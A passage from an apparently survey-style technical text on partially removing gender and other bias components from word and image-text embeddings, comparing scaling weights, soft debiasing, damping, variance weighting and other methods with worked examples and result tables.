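|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | −0.36 | 0.84 | 0.614 | 0.614 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | −0.18 | 0.42 | 0.744 | 0.861 |
| 0.8 | 0.096 | −0.072 | 0.168 | 0.780 | 0.945 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.787 | 0.962 |

Removing half of the component produces 71% of the increase in cosine that full removal would, and θ = 0.8 produces 95% of it.

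### What renormalising changes

The edited vectors are shorter than 1. A vector that had length 1 and component c along b now has length √(1 − θ(2 − θ)c²), so after division by that length its component is

(1 − θ)c / √(1 − θ(2 − θ)c²).

At θ = 0.5, nurse has length √0.8272 = 0.910 before renormalising and a component of 0.24/0.910 = 0.264 afterwards. This is 55% of the original 0.48, rather than 50%. Engineer keeps 53%, and the gap between the two words is 0.453 instead of 0.42. Renormalising also enlarges nurse's other two coordinates by 10%, which changes the part orthogonal to b. To keep exactly half the component after renormalising, nurse would need θ = 0.548 and engineer θ = 0.526.

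These vectors have unusually large gender components. An occupation word with the average component of 0.08 keeps 50.1% of it, so the discrepancy is negligible in most real embeddings.

### Weights above 1

If θ is greater than 1, then 1 − θ is negative and the association changes sign. With θ = 1.5, nurse has a component of −0.24 and is associated with "he" as strongly as it is associated with "she" when θ = 0.5. With θ = 2, the component is −0.48 and the new vector is the mirror image of the original in the plane orthogonal to b, so applying the same operation again restores the original.

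Ishibashi, Sudoh and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection-based Word Attribute Transfer*, used reflection to turn "king" into "queen" and "queen" into "king" without telling the program which gender the input has. Their formula is

v' = v − 2[((v − c)·a)/(a·a)]a,

which is the case θ = 2 with b = a/‖a‖, except that the point c allows the mirror to lie away from the origin. In word2vec vectors, one learned mirror took only 20.8% of the gendered test words to their counterparts, although it left 99.8% of the words without gender where they were. Ishibashi and colleagues explain that many pairs are not symmetrical. "Actress" is always female, for example, but "actor" is often neutral. Letting the mirror vary from word to word raised the success rate to 41.7%. (The test had only 12 pairs, so these percentages are rough.)

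Accidentally setting the weight θ above 1 has different effects in different systems. If a search engine edits both queries and pages, θ and 2 − θ give identical dot products, so raising θ from 1 to 2 gradually restores the original bias. If it edits only the queries, or if a fixed classifier receives the edited vectors, setting θ above 1 can make the system favour the opposite group.

Running the edit twice is another easy mistake. At θ = 1 the second pass changes nothing, because the first has already removed the whole component, but two passes at θ = 0.5 remove as much as one pass at θ = 0.75.

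### Several directions with separate weights

With orthogonal unit vectors b₁, …, b_k, each direction can have its own weight:

x' = x − Σⱼ θⱼ(x·bⱼ)bⱼ

With a weight of 1 for gender and 0.5 for age, this formula reduces an embedding's gender component from 0.4 to 0 and its age component from 0.3 to 0.15. Kresin and colleagues set every weight to 1.

The directions have to be orthogonal. The two gender directions that Dev and Phillips estimated, from names and from word pairs, have a dot product of 0.809. Suppose someone subtracts both projections in full from a vector that equals b₁. The result is

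b₁ − b₁ − 0.809b₂ = −0.809b₂,

which has a component of −0.65 along b₁. The edit has subtracted the shared part twice and reversed the association. To avoid this, replace b₂ with b₂ − (b₂·b₁)b₁ and scale it to length 1. The weight θ₂ then controls only what b₂ does not share with b₁, so the order matters. If a gender direction and an age direction overlap, the one that comes first determines what happens to the overlap.

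### Why retraining can undo a partial removal

Any value of θ other than 1 leaves enough information to reconstruct the original embedding. Since x'·b = (1 − θ)(x·b), the original component is x·b = (x'·b)/(1 − θ). Substituting this into x = x' + θ(x·b)b gives the inverse:

x = x' + [θ/(1 − θ)](x'·b)b

For nurse at θ = 0.8, the factor in square brackets is 4, and 0.096 + 4 × 0.096 = 0.48. At θ = 1 the formula divides by zero, because embeddings that differ only along b have become the same vector. When θ is just below 1, the inverse multiplies rounding errors in the component by a large factor, 1/(1 − θ), so vectors stored with few digits may lose the component slightly before θ reaches 1.

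A downstream model can exploit this without anyone knowing b or θ. Let w·x + c be the score that a linear model gives to the original embeddings. On the edited embeddings, the weights

v = w + [θ/(1 − θ)](w·b)b

give exactly the same scores, since v·x' = w·x. Only the weight along b has changed, from w·b to (w·b)/(1 − θ). It is twice as large at θ = 0.5, 5 times at θ = 0.8 and 100 times at θ = 0.99.

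Training without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) minimises only the loss, and for any θ below 1 the lowest achievable loss is the same before and after the edit. If only one set of weights achieves it, the retrained model makes the same predictions at θ = 0.99 as at θ = 0, with the same group gap. A new probe trained without regularisation also predicts the protected attribute as well as before. The information along b disappears only at θ = 1.

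Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved a closely related result for full removal in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. Two projections that remove the same subspace lead to the same predictions after unregularised retraining, even if they change the rest of the embedding differently, because an invertible linear map connects the two sets of edited data. Such a map also connects partially edited embeddings to the originals, so unregularised retraining after partial removal gives the same predictions as with no removal. Partial removal also fails the equal-means condition in *LEACE*, because any difference between the group means along the bias direction remains nonzero when θ ≠ 1.

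Nonlinear classifiers don't lose anything either. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) proves that the lowest error any classifier can achieve when predicting the group, averaged equally over the two groups, is

½(1 − d),

where d is the total variation distance between the groups' distributions. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An invertible edit leaves d unchanged. At θ = 0.8, for instance, the gap between the group averages along b shrinks to a fifth, but so does the spread within each group, and the groups overlap exactly as much as before.

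Moving the groups closer together without shrinking their spread works only a little better. In an example based on one from the same paper, one group's values are spread evenly between 4.5 and 5.5 and the other's between −5.5 and −4.5. A partial repair that moves both groups towards the centre leaves group membership perfectly predictable until they have covered 90% of the distance.

The paper therefore recommends random repair, which fully repairs each person's data with probability λ and otherwise leaves the data unchanged. This guarantees that d is at most 1 − λ. However, random repair is hard to use in some industries. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) points out that lenders are not allowed to use the protected attribute in training or prediction, or to introduce randomness into the input data.

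### How regularisation penalises the recovery

Most practical models do have some regularisation. A common form adds λ‖v‖² to the loss, where λ now sets the strength of the penalty. Split the original weights into a part w⊥ orthogonal to b and a component ω = w·b. The penalty on the original embeddings is λ(‖w⊥‖² + ω²). To give the same scores on the edited embeddings, the model has to pay

λ(‖w⊥‖² + ω²/(1 − θ)²).

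The extra penalty is λω²[1/(1 − θ)² − 1], which is 3λω² at θ = 0.5, 24λω² at θ = 0.8 and 99λω² at θ = 0.9. Training on the edited embeddings is therefore equivalent to training on the original ones with a heavier penalty along b.

How much this discourages the model depends on λ. Take a linear regression that minimises the average squared error plus λ‖v‖², and suppose that the component along b has variance s² and is uncorrelated with the other coordinates. If κ is its covariance with the outcome, the fitted weight along b is

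(1 − θ)κ / ((1 − θ)²s² + λ).

Multiplying by 1 − θ expresses this weight in terms of the original component. Compared with the unregularised weight κ/s², the share that survives is

1 / (1 + (λ/s²)/(1 − θ)²).

| Penalty λ/s² | θ = 0 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.8 | θ = 0.9 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 96% | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 4% | 1% | 0% |

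With the weak penalty in the second row, removing half of the component barely affects a retrained model. More training data can weaken the effect further, because some software adds a fixed penalty to the total loss, so the penalty per example falls as the data grow. Whitening the embeddings before training removes the effect completely, because it rescales every direction to the same variance.

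Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023) similarly rely on regularisation in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*. They concatenate a representation without linear group information with a scaled-down copy of the ordinary one. At any scale above zero, the combination still contains all the original information, but a model with regularised weights has trouble using the small copy and is approximately fair. In their experiments, adjusting the scale traded accuracy against fairness. This is good evidence for models trained with a suitable penalty, but not for models that someone else will train.

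### Where θ has a dependable effect

The effect is most predictable when no later model is trained on the edited vectors. This is the case in a similarity search with fixed embeddings, where the (1 − θ)² rule applies directly. Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a related form of softening on a frozen CLIP model and a collection of celebrity photographs. They softened the bias axis itself before projecting, so their softening setting is not θ. The KL divergence between the gender mix of the search results and that of the whole collection was 0.114 before debiasing, 0.079 with the softened axis and 0.035 with the unsoftened one.

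A frozen linear classifier with weights w also responds predictably. The difference between the groups' average scores changes from w·δ to

w·δ − θ(δ·b)(w·b),

which is (1 − θ)(w·δ) if b is the direction of the mean difference. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (2022) tests this situation with the biographies used in earlier experiments. It mixes projected and original embeddings in a proportion that is algebraically the same as θ, and feeds the mixture to classifiers trained on the original embeddings. As the weight rose from 0 to 1, the classifiers became less accurate at predicting both gender and profession.

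The gender classifier was frozen too, so its falling accuracy doesn't show that the gender information was gone. The paper notes that an adversary could attack the approach and that the mixture may be invertible. It suggests using the method with services that cannot be retrained, especially if their operators have no malicious intent.

The optimal-transport study also kept its classifiers fixed, which helps explain why partial repair worked there even though, in theory, it can leave gender fully predictable. On US census data, a logistic regression predicted a high income for women about half as often as for men, a ratio of 0.496. Moving the groups 55% of the way towards each other was enough to bring the confidence interval for this ratio to 0.8.

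Setting θ < 1 offers little protection for embeddings that an organisation shares with others. In the chest X-ray example of He and colleagues, an attacker at a hospital that receives the embeddings could know from the hospital's records which of its patients had a chest tube. The attacker can train a new classifier on the released embeddings without access to the edit, and that classifier could enlarge its weight along b to compensate for the partial removal.

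### When to keep some group information

*Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Hindi and Marathi* (2022) objects to full projection of every vector because it changes words that are gendered by definition, such as "king" and "queen". A moderate θ keeps these two words distinct, but it also leaves the same fraction of the stereotype in "nurse". It is better to use θ = 0 for words like "queen" and a high θ for words like "nurse". Sugino and Itoh's method allows a different weight for each category of words.

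Intermediate values are easier to justify for words that don't fit either list, because neither 0 nor 1 is obviously right for them. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention "beard" and "estrogen". Some women have beards, and men also have small amounts of estrogen. "Nursing" is neutral as a profession but not when it means breastfeeding.

In medicine, group information can be part of the correct answer. A system that retrieves screening advice should connect women with ovarian cancer and men with prostate cancer. Removing an attribute may also achieve little if the permitted result already reveals it. Suppose that a disease affects 70% of one group and 10% of another. He and colleagues show that someone who knows only the diagnosis can then rank a random member of the first group above a random member of the second with probability

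½ + |0.7 − 0.1|/2 = 0.8,

counting ties as half. Hiding this association in the embedding wouldn't hide it from anyone who has the diagnosis, and could make the diagnosis harder to predict. This argument doesn't cover information beyond the diagnosis, such as whether a patient had a chest tube.

Someone who searches for "a photo of a female doctor" wants the system to use gender. In the earlier three-coordinate example, that query is (0.8, −0.6, 0). A picture of a female doctor in a corridor is (0.6, −0.48, 0.64), and one of a male doctor is (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). Their dot products with the query are 0.768 and 0.192 before the edit, 0.552 and 0.408 at θ = 0.5, and 0.48 for both at θ = 1. Partial removal still puts the right picture first. But it would also still favor pictures of men for a "doctor" query that leans male only because of the training text. A search engine can avoid this by leaving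 queries that explicitly ask for a gender unedited and fully editing the rest.

The main argument against keeping a residue is that a small difference in scores can make a large difference to who gets selected. Suppose that women's average score is one standard deviation below men's because of the component along b, and that scores within each group are normally distributed, with almost all of their spread coming from other coordinates. If an employer accepts people who score more than two standard deviations above the midpoint of the two averages, it selects 6.7% of men and 0.6% of women, a ratio of about 11 to 1. With θ = 0.5 it selects 4.0% of men and 1.2% of women, so men are still more than three times as likely to be selected. Even with θ = 0.8 they are 1.6 times as likely.

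Partial removal works less well for near-ties, because any remaining bias component can decide the ranking. John's page stays above Mary's otherwise identical page for every θ below 1. Bolukbasi and colleagues account for such cases in their measure of direct bias, the average of |cos(x, b)|ᶜ over neutral words, where a smaller exponent c is stricter. Partial removal lowers the score when c = 1, but when c = 0 every word with any component along b counts fully, so only full removal helps. They suggest using c = 0 in settings such as college admissions, where even a slight preference by gender would be unacceptable.

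"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker? Debiasing Word Embeddings" accepts that gender associations could be useful statistics in specific applications, but recommends that developers "err on the side of neutrality". For ranking people in hiring or admissions, this favours removing the whole component (θ = 1) unless there is a specific reason to keep the attribute. A lower θ is easier to defend in document or image search, where the component may help the user and a small residue is less likely to deprive anyone of an opportunity.

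## Other ways to keep part of the component

The scaling weight θ removes the same fraction of every embedding's component along b. In other methods, the amount removed can depend on factors such as how much the edit disturbs similarities between words, how far a word lies from the bias axis, or how large a group gap the user will tolerate. With realistic numbers, two of these methods are close to using a constant θ, and a third is close to full removal. The method based on a tolerated gap shifts whole groups, which requires knowing who belongs to each group.

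### A penalty for changing similarities

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed soft debiasing for cases like "grandfather", where equalising a pair would delete a useful difference. Put all the word vectors into the columns of a matrix W and the neutral words into the columns of N. The method looks for one matrix T that replaces every vector x with Tx and minimises

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(Tb)‖²,

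where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all the entries of a matrix. The entries of WᵀW are the dot products between all pairs of words, so the part before the plus sign (the similarity term) measures how much the edit changes similarities. The part after it (the bias term) adds up the squared dot products between the edited neutral words and the edited bias direction. The parameter λ sets the balance. At λ = 0 the best choice is to change nothing, and a larger λ removes more of the component. A last step divides every vector by its length.

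Finding T directly is awkward because the similarity term contains fourth powers of its entries. But T appears only in the product X = TᵀT, and in terms of X the objective is quadratic:

‖Wᵀ(X − I)W‖² + λ‖NᵀXb‖²

The only constraint is that X must be positive semidefinite (vᵀXv ≥ 0 for every vector v), as any matrix of the form TᵀT is. The task is therefore a semidefinite program, which is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

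The remaining difficulty is size. With 400,000 words, the matrix in the similarity term has 160 billion entries. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore decompose W into UΣVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and Σ is diagonal. Multiplying by V doesn't change a sum of squares, so the similarity term equals

‖ΣUᵀ(X − I)UΣ‖²,

which involves a matrix of only 300 × 300, or 90,000 entries, however large the vocabulary is.

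A very large λ gives the same result as the hard method for neutral words but not for gendered words, which the hard method spares. Bolukbasi and colleagues state the equivalence without this exception. T applies to every word, and with thousands of neutral words in 300 dimensions, the bias term can reach zero only if T maps b to the zero vector. "She" and "he" then lose their gender components too. The limit therefore resembles the method Dev and Phillips later used, which projects every word.

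### What λ = 0.2 means

A simplified case shows how λ relates to θ. Suppose that T only multiplies the component along b by a factor k = 1 − θ, and that nearly all words are neutral. Let S be the sum of the squared components (x·b)² over the vocabulary. The dot product of x and y then changes by (1 − k²)(x·b)(y·b), and the objective becomes

(1 − k²)²S² + λk⁴S.

Setting the derivative with respect to k² to zero gives

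k² = S/(S + λ), so θ = 1 − √(S/(S + λ)).

The same λ removes less from a larger vocabulary, because the similarity term grows with the square of S, while the bias term grows only in proportion to S. Bolukbasi and colleagues used λ = 0.2. If the squared components average 0.0064, the square of the 0.08 they found for occupations, S is about 169 for their 26,377 words. The formula then gives θ = 0.0006, which is almost no debiasing. Removing half of the component would take a λ of about 500.

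In the reported analogy test with crowd workers, soft debiasing removed less gender bias than hard debiasing. Two benchmark scores also fell, from 54.5 to 54.2 on word similarity and from 57.0% to 56.8% on analogies, which seems too much for such a tiny edit. The software used may have scaled the two terms differently from the printed formula. Anyone who uses this method should choose λ by measuring how much of x·b is left, because a value copied from another paper may have a quite different effect.

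### Extensions to several groups and to neural networks

Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, extended the method to attributes with more than two groups. They replaced the pairs with sets that have one word per group, subtracted each set's average from its members, and took the first k principal components of the differences as the bias subspace. This subspace replaces b, and the rest of the method stays the same.

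They tested hard and soft debiasing on word2vec vectors trained on about 56 million sentences by American Reddit users, again with λ = 0.2. They measured bias with MAC, the average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between group words such as "church" and "mosque" and attribute words such as "violent", and treated values closer to 1 as less biased.

| Attribute | Original MAC | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
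|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.700 | 0.747 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.934 | 0.894 |

Soft debiasing scored better for gender and race, which is odd for a method meant to change similarities less. The measure may explain this. MAC averages over all the groups, so it rises whenever group words and attribute words move apart, even if one group stays much closer to "violent" than another. Scattering the vectors at random would give a score close to 1.

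Manzini and colleagues also retrained a part-of-speech tagger on the edited vectors. After hard debiasing, its F1 score fell by 0.014 for gender, 0.017 for race and 0.034 for religion. After soft debiasing, it rose by 0.002 for gender and fell by 0.001 for race and 0.010 for religion. These results favour soft debiasing, but some gains reported for other tasks in the same table would push F1 above 1, which is impossible, so the figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

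*From Prejudice to Parity* (Rakshit, Singh and colleagues, 2024) replaces the matrix T with a neural network and keeps the same two-part objective. Rakshit and colleagues wanted to handle the longer embeddings of large language models. They found that one layer was enough for small models, but embeddings of more than about 4,000 numbers needed three. MAC rose by an average of 0.64 for gender and race and 0.61 for religion, which means that the average similarity between group words and attribute words fell by that much. Even when two words both have gender components of 0.3, gender contributes only 0.09 to their similarity, so the network must have changed far more than the bias.

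### Damping by distance from the bias axis

Dev and Phillips wanted to protect words that are gendered by definition without having to list them. They reasoned that such words have a component along b but also lie far from the bias axis, because they have plenty of other meaning. Let x⊥ = x − (x·b)b be the part of x orthogonal to b, and η = ‖x⊥‖ its length. Apart from an offset that centres the components on the gendered pairs, the edited vector is

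x' = x⊥ + f(η)(x·b)b,

so f(η) is the fraction of the component that the edit keeps. Full projection has f = 0 for every word. Dev and Phillips tried three alternatives:

f₁ = σ²/(η + 1)², f₂ = exp(−η²/σ²), f₃ = max(0, σ/(2η))

They chose σ by comparing how much the edit changed 1,000 names strongly associated with one gender, which should change a lot, and 1,000 frequent words, which should change little. A value of about 1 worked best for all three functions.

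As printed, however, the functions do the opposite of what Dev and Phillips intended. All three decrease as η grows, so a word far from the axis keeps less of its component than a word close to it. The three functions keep 25%, 37% and 50% of the component at η = 1, and 3%, almost nothing and 10% at η = 5. Unnormalised GloVe vectors are often several units long, so the damped versions were probably close to full projection for most words.

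| Edit | Profession rankings | Occupation analogies | WEAT | WordSimilarity-353 | SimLex-999 | Google Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full projection | 0.996 | 0.283 | 1.233 | 0.627 | 0.321 | 0.565 |
| f₁ | 0.994 | 0.280 | 1.253 | 0.628 | 0.324 | 0.571 |
| f₂ | 0.995 | 0.292 | 1.245 | 0.627 | 0.324 | 0.569 |
| f₃ | 0.997 | 0.287 | 1.241 | 0.627 | 0.324 | 0.569 |

The results fit that explanation. Full projection lowered accuracy on the Google analogies by 0.058, and damping recovered at most 0.006 of that. WEAT scores got slightly worse with all three functions. Dev and Phillips conclude that plain projection is roughly as good unless the user wants to keep as much structure as possible. If they ran the formulas as printed, the idea of sparing words with a lot of other meaning remains untested.

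### Weighting directions by the variance they explain

When several directions carry group information, some are better estimated than others. Dawkins (2021), in *Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference*, removes more of the component along the directions that explain more of the difference between groups:

x' = x − Σᵢ aᵢ(x·gᵢ)gᵢ

Here g₁, g₂, … are the principal components of the differences between each of 100 women's names and each of 100 men's names, and aᵢ is the share of the variance that gᵢ explains. If g₁ explains 40% and g₂ explains 10%, the edit removes 40% of a vector's component along g₁ and 10% of its component along g₂. Dawkins used four directions.

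The test uses natural language inference, where a model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). "A person prepared a meal" doesn't imply "He prepared a meal" or "She prepared a meal", so the right answer for both is "neutral". With ordinary GloVe vectors, the model gave a 93% probability that the "he" sentence follows and a 24% probability that the "she" sentence does. Dawkins calls this marked attribute bias, since the model treats male as the default and female as something that has to be stated. The error is the average distance between the model's probabilities (neutral, follows, contradicts) and the ideal (1, 0, 0).

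Dawkins took the GloVe variant that concentrates gender in one coordinate, dropped that coordinate, and then applied the edit. On nouns such as "man" and "lady", this variant had the lowest error of any embedding tested so far.

| Edit | Error | Difference between male and female nouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.149 | 0.115 |
| Four directions removed in full (every aᵢ = 1) | 0.150 | 0.160 |
| Four directions removed in proportion to variance | 0.111 | 0.087 |

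This comparison isolates the effect of softness, because only the weights differ between the last two rows. Dawkins also tried the other 23 ways of assigning the four weights to the four directions, and none had a lower error. No test used the same fraction for all four directions, so it is unclear how well a constant θ would have worked.

Other measures of group information hardly changed. A classifier recovered the words' original gender associations with 99.2% accuracy after the edit, compared with 99.3% before, as expected from the invertibility argument, since no weight was equal to 1. Dawkins trained a new inference model for each embedding, so the improvement must come from how training responds to smaller components, and it may not carry over to other models. The result also leaves out the hardest cases, "he" and "she", on which the starting embedding had an error of 0.990.

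The directions may reflect age or nationality as well as gender, because pairing every name with every other resembles the random pairing that made PCA fail on Spotify's users. Dawkins found that the new bias measure, which is built on these directions, correlates only weakly with the ordinary component along b.

Dawkins suggests a similar weighting for INLP, based on how far each round's classifier scores above chance. A direction whose classifier does no better than guessing would get a weight of zero.

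### A tolerated gap between group averages

In *FairProp*, Kariotakis and Konar (2026) choose how large a gap between groups to accept and remove only the excess. Their method is for graph neural networks, which make predictions about members of a network, such as social media users, by repeatedly mixing each person's embedding with those of their neighbours. People tend to have ties within their own group, so the mixing can widen the gap between groups. FairProp corrects the group averages after every round of mixing.

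For two groups with n₀ and n₁ members, let g be the difference between their averages on one feature, meaning one coordinate of the embedding. If |g| is at most the tolerance δ, the feature stays as it is. Otherwise the method moves the groups towards each other until the gap is exactly δ, and it does so with the smallest total squared change. Everyone in the first group moves by

(|g| − δ) × n₁/(n₀ + n₁),

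and everyone in the second group moves the other way by (|g| − δ) × n₀/(n₀ + n₁). Take 80 people in one group and 20 in the other, a gap of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.1. The excess is 0.4, so the larger group moves by 0.08 and the smaller one by 0.32. With δ = 0 the two averages coincide.

Removing a constant fraction θ of the component shrinks the spread within each group along with the gap between them, which is why a retrained classifier can undo it. Shifting the groups closer together narrows the gap but leaves the spread unchanged. Suppose two groups have normally distributed values with averages two standard deviations apart. The best possible guess about someone's group is then right 84% of the time. Shifting the groups until their averages are half a standard deviation apart lowers this to 60%, whereas θ = 0.75 produces the same gap but leaves the accuracy at 84%. The advantage of shifting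 is smaller when the groups barely overlap to begin with.

The shift depends on each person's group, so the method needs everyone's group label, even to make predictions. Lenders can't apply random repair because they aren't allowed to use the protected attribute, and the same rule would prevent them from using this method.

The tolerance δ also limits the gap between groups in a model's results. If a linear model with weights v predicts a number from the embedding, the groups' average predictions differ by at most ‖v‖ times the distance between their average embeddings. Because δ applies to each feature separately, that distance can reach δ√m for m features, or 8δ for 64 features. For classifiers, Kariotakis and Konar's bound has another term that depends on the spread within each group, so equal averages don't guarantee equal selection rates.

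Their main experiments use δ = 0. On four classification datasets, the gap in positive predictions fell from 3.5–18.4 percentage points to 0.2–3.5, while accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points, so there is little reason to tolerate a gap on these tasks. The exception was a regression task on German credit data, where full equalisation raised the average error from 0.404 to 0.481. A tolerance above zero reversed part of that increase.

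### A closed-form compromise for image-text models

The method of Lian and colleagues has no setting to tune, because a formula determines how much of the bias component each embedding keeps. An embedding x of length 1 has a component x∥ of length c in the bias subspace and a remainder x⊥ of length r = √(1 − c²).

The edited embedding u should also have length 1. It should have a small component in the bias subspace, which Lian and colleagues call leakage, and stay similar to x. Moving u out of the plane that contains x∥ and x⊥ would reduce its similarity to x without lowering the leakage, so the best candidates lie on a circle in that plane:

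u = α(x∥/c) + √(1 − α²)(x⊥/r)

The leakage is L = α. The loss of similarity is

V = 1 − u·x = 1 − αc − r√(1 − α²).

At α = c, u is the original embedding, with leakage c and no loss. At α = 0, it is the fully projected and renormalised embedding, with no leakage and a loss of 1 − r. Between these points, lowering the leakage always raises the loss, so choosing α requires a rule.

Lian and colleagues minimise the worst case over all possible ways of weighting the two, which amounts to minimising whichever is larger. In the proof, they first divide each by its maximum, so that both run from 0 to 1. The larger one is then smallest where the two are equal:

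α/c = (1 − αc − r√(1 − α²))/(1 − r)

Let E = c + (1 − r)/c. Rearranging gives r√(1 − α²) = 1 − Eα, and squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation,

(E² + r²)α² − 2Eα + c² = 0.

The smaller root is the valid one:

α* = (E − r√(E² − c²))/(E² + r²)

For the nurse vector (0.48, 0.64, 0.60), c = 0.48, r = 0.877 and E = 0.736, so α* = 0.188. The new vector is (0.188, 0.717, 0.672). Its leakage is 39% of the original 0.48, and its loss of similarity is 0.048, which is 39% of the 0.123 lost under full projection. Subtracting a constant fraction θ = 0.65 of the component and then renormalising gives the same vector.

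The equivalent θ hardly varies. For small components, the condition for α* simplifies to t = (1 − t)², where t is the share of the component that the embedding keeps. This gives t = (3 − √5)/2 = 0.382, so θ = 1 − t is about 0.62. θ is 0.62 for an embedding with c = 0.08, 0.65 for the nurse vector, and only 0.73 at c = 0.8. In practice, the formula is close to using a constant θ of 0.62 and renormalising.

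That number depends on dividing each quantity by its maximum. Without this step, the same rule gives θ = 0.84 for the nurse vector and 0.96 for an embedding with c = 0.08. If the loss were the distance between the old and new vectors instead of 1 minus their cosine, the normalised rule would keep about half of a small component. The formula finds the best compromise under one particular definition, but the derivation doesn't show that this definition suits a hiring tool or an image search.

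The method guarantees a limit on how much the similarity between a picture and a caption can change. The change is at most √(2V_I) + √(2V_T), where V_I and V_T are the losses for the picture and the caption. When both have c = 0.08, the limit is 0.10, compared with 0.16 for full projection. Lian and colleagues point out that this limit covers similarity within the embedding space and doesn't directly guarantee any level of F1 or recall.

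### Whether the experiments test softness

Besides the COCO and Flickr30K searches described earlier, Lian and colleagues ran classification and image generation tests on their method and on Orth-Proj, which removes the whole span of the prompts. They used CLIP to classify hair colour in CelebA's celebrity portraits and 18 occupations in FACET's photographs of people. They also used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures for 34 occupations.

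| Test | Unmodified | Orth-Proj | Closed form |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, F1 | 54.0 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| CelebA, true-positive-rate gap | 25.1 | 26.0 | 23.6 |
| FACET, F1 | 70.8 | 68.6 | 70.7 |
| FACET, true-positive-rate gap | 8.9 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| COCO, correct picture in top five | 83.8 | 74.5 | 81.1 |
| COCO, over-representation in top 1,000 | 13.4 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| Flickr30K, correct picture in top five | 91.0 | 84.4 | 90.4 |
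| Flickr30K, over-representation in top 1,000 | 20.3 | 14.1 | 11.8 |
| Generation, gender imbalance | 47.9 | 39.6 | 39.7 |
| Generation, correct gender when the prompt states it | 75.4 | 53.4 | 74.6 |

All values are multiplied by 100. The gaps are averages over classes, and the CelebA gap compares four combinations of gender and age. An imbalance of 39.7 means an average gender split of about 78 to 22, compared with 84 to 16 for the unmodified model, so neither method came close to an even split. The gain in F1 on CelebA may be specific to this version of CLIP, since F1 fell from 60.7 to 58.5 with another version, ResNet50.

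The closed-form method did better than Orth-Proj in nearly every row, but keeping part of the component is only one of the differences between them. The closed-form method also removes only the difference between the prompts, averages several phrasings, and edits image embeddings as well as text embeddings (except in image generation). The ablation study varies the phrasings, the language model that writes them and the kind of embedding edited, but it never sets α to 0, so it cannot show how much keeping part of the component contributes.

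PRISM-mini, another earlier method, also projects out the span but edits both image and text embeddings. Its F1 was 50.4 on CelebA and 69.2 on FACET, only slightly above Orth-Proj, so editing both kinds of embedding doesn't explain the better accuracy. Editing both does help with fairness. When Lian and colleagues edited only the text embeddings, over-representation on Flickr30K rose from 11.8 to 13.3, much closer to Orth-Proj's 14.1.

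The smaller gaps in the table probably come from the better subspace and from editing both pictures and text. Softening is an unlikely cause, because keeping part of a component should leave more bias than removing all of it. In the image search by Bărbălau and colleagues described earlier, the softened version left more than twice as much imbalance as the unsoftened one.

The last row is the best evidence for keeping part of the component. As in the earlier search example, full removal would make the prompts for a male and a female doctor identical, so the generator could match the requested gender only by chance. Orth-Proj's 53.4% is close to chance. Any method that gets such prompts right has to keep some of the difference. The closed-form method did so while reducing the imbalance for neutral prompts as much as Orth-Proj did. Lian and colleagues did not test the simpler option of exempting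 prompts that state a gender.

### Comparison of the methods

The table shows what a user of each method has to choose and supply, and what the mathematics guarantees in return.

| Method | What the user tunes | Data needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant weight | θ | A bias direction | Exactly 1 − θ of the component remains before renormalising |
| Soft debiasing (Bolukbasi and colleagues; Manzini and colleagues) | λ | A bias subspace, the whole vocabulary and a list of neutral words | The best balance for the chosen λ, but no fixed limit on what remains |
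| Neural soft debiasing (Rakshit and colleagues) | λ, network size and training settings | The same as for soft debiasing | None |
| Damping (Dev and Phillips) | The function f and σ | A bias direction, plus word lists to check σ | The part orthogonal to b stays the same, apart from a shared offset |
| Variance weighting (Dawkins) | The number of directions | Names associated with each group | A share 1 − aᵢ remains along each direction |
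| Tolerated gap (Kariotakis and Konar) | δ | A group label for every person | Group averages differ by at most δ on each feature |
| Closed form (Lian and colleagues) | Nothing | Text prompts for each group | A smaller loss of similarity than full projection, with leakage α* |

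## Why stronger removal costs accuracy

Some methods keep part of the component along b because a downstream model may need it. The loss in accuracy from a stronger edit depends mainly on how heavily the model relies on b.

### How far a score moves

Suppose that a linear model gives each embedding the score w·x, and that its weights w stay the same after the edit. Substituting x' = x − θ(x·b)b gives

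w·x' − w·x = −θ(w·b)(x·b).

Removal changes a person's score by the product of the fraction removed, the weight the model puts on the bias direction (w·b) and the person's component along it (x·b). If w·b = 0.5 and x·b = 0.08, full removal lowers the score by 0.04, so the decision can change only if the person's score was within 0.04 of the cut-off.

A model that chooses between several occupations computes a score for each with a separate weight vector and picks the occupation with the highest score. The edit changes the difference between the scores of occupations j and k by −θ((wⱼ − w_k)·b)(x·b). If the model gives b the same weight for both occupations, removing b can't change which of the two has the higher score.

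*Bounded Degradation in Latent Representation Under Bias Subspace Removal* (Amin, Nemeth and Jesser, 2025) uses a bound of this kind to explain why removing the main bias direction barely hurts classification. Under its Bounded Degradation Theorem, a classifier's logits (the raw scores it converts into probabilities) shift only by a bounded amount unless the classifier aligns heavily with the removed axis, and this preserves accuracy. For a linear classifier, the formula above gives such a bound directly. Since |x·b| is at most ‖x‖, no score moves by more than θ|w·b|‖x‖.

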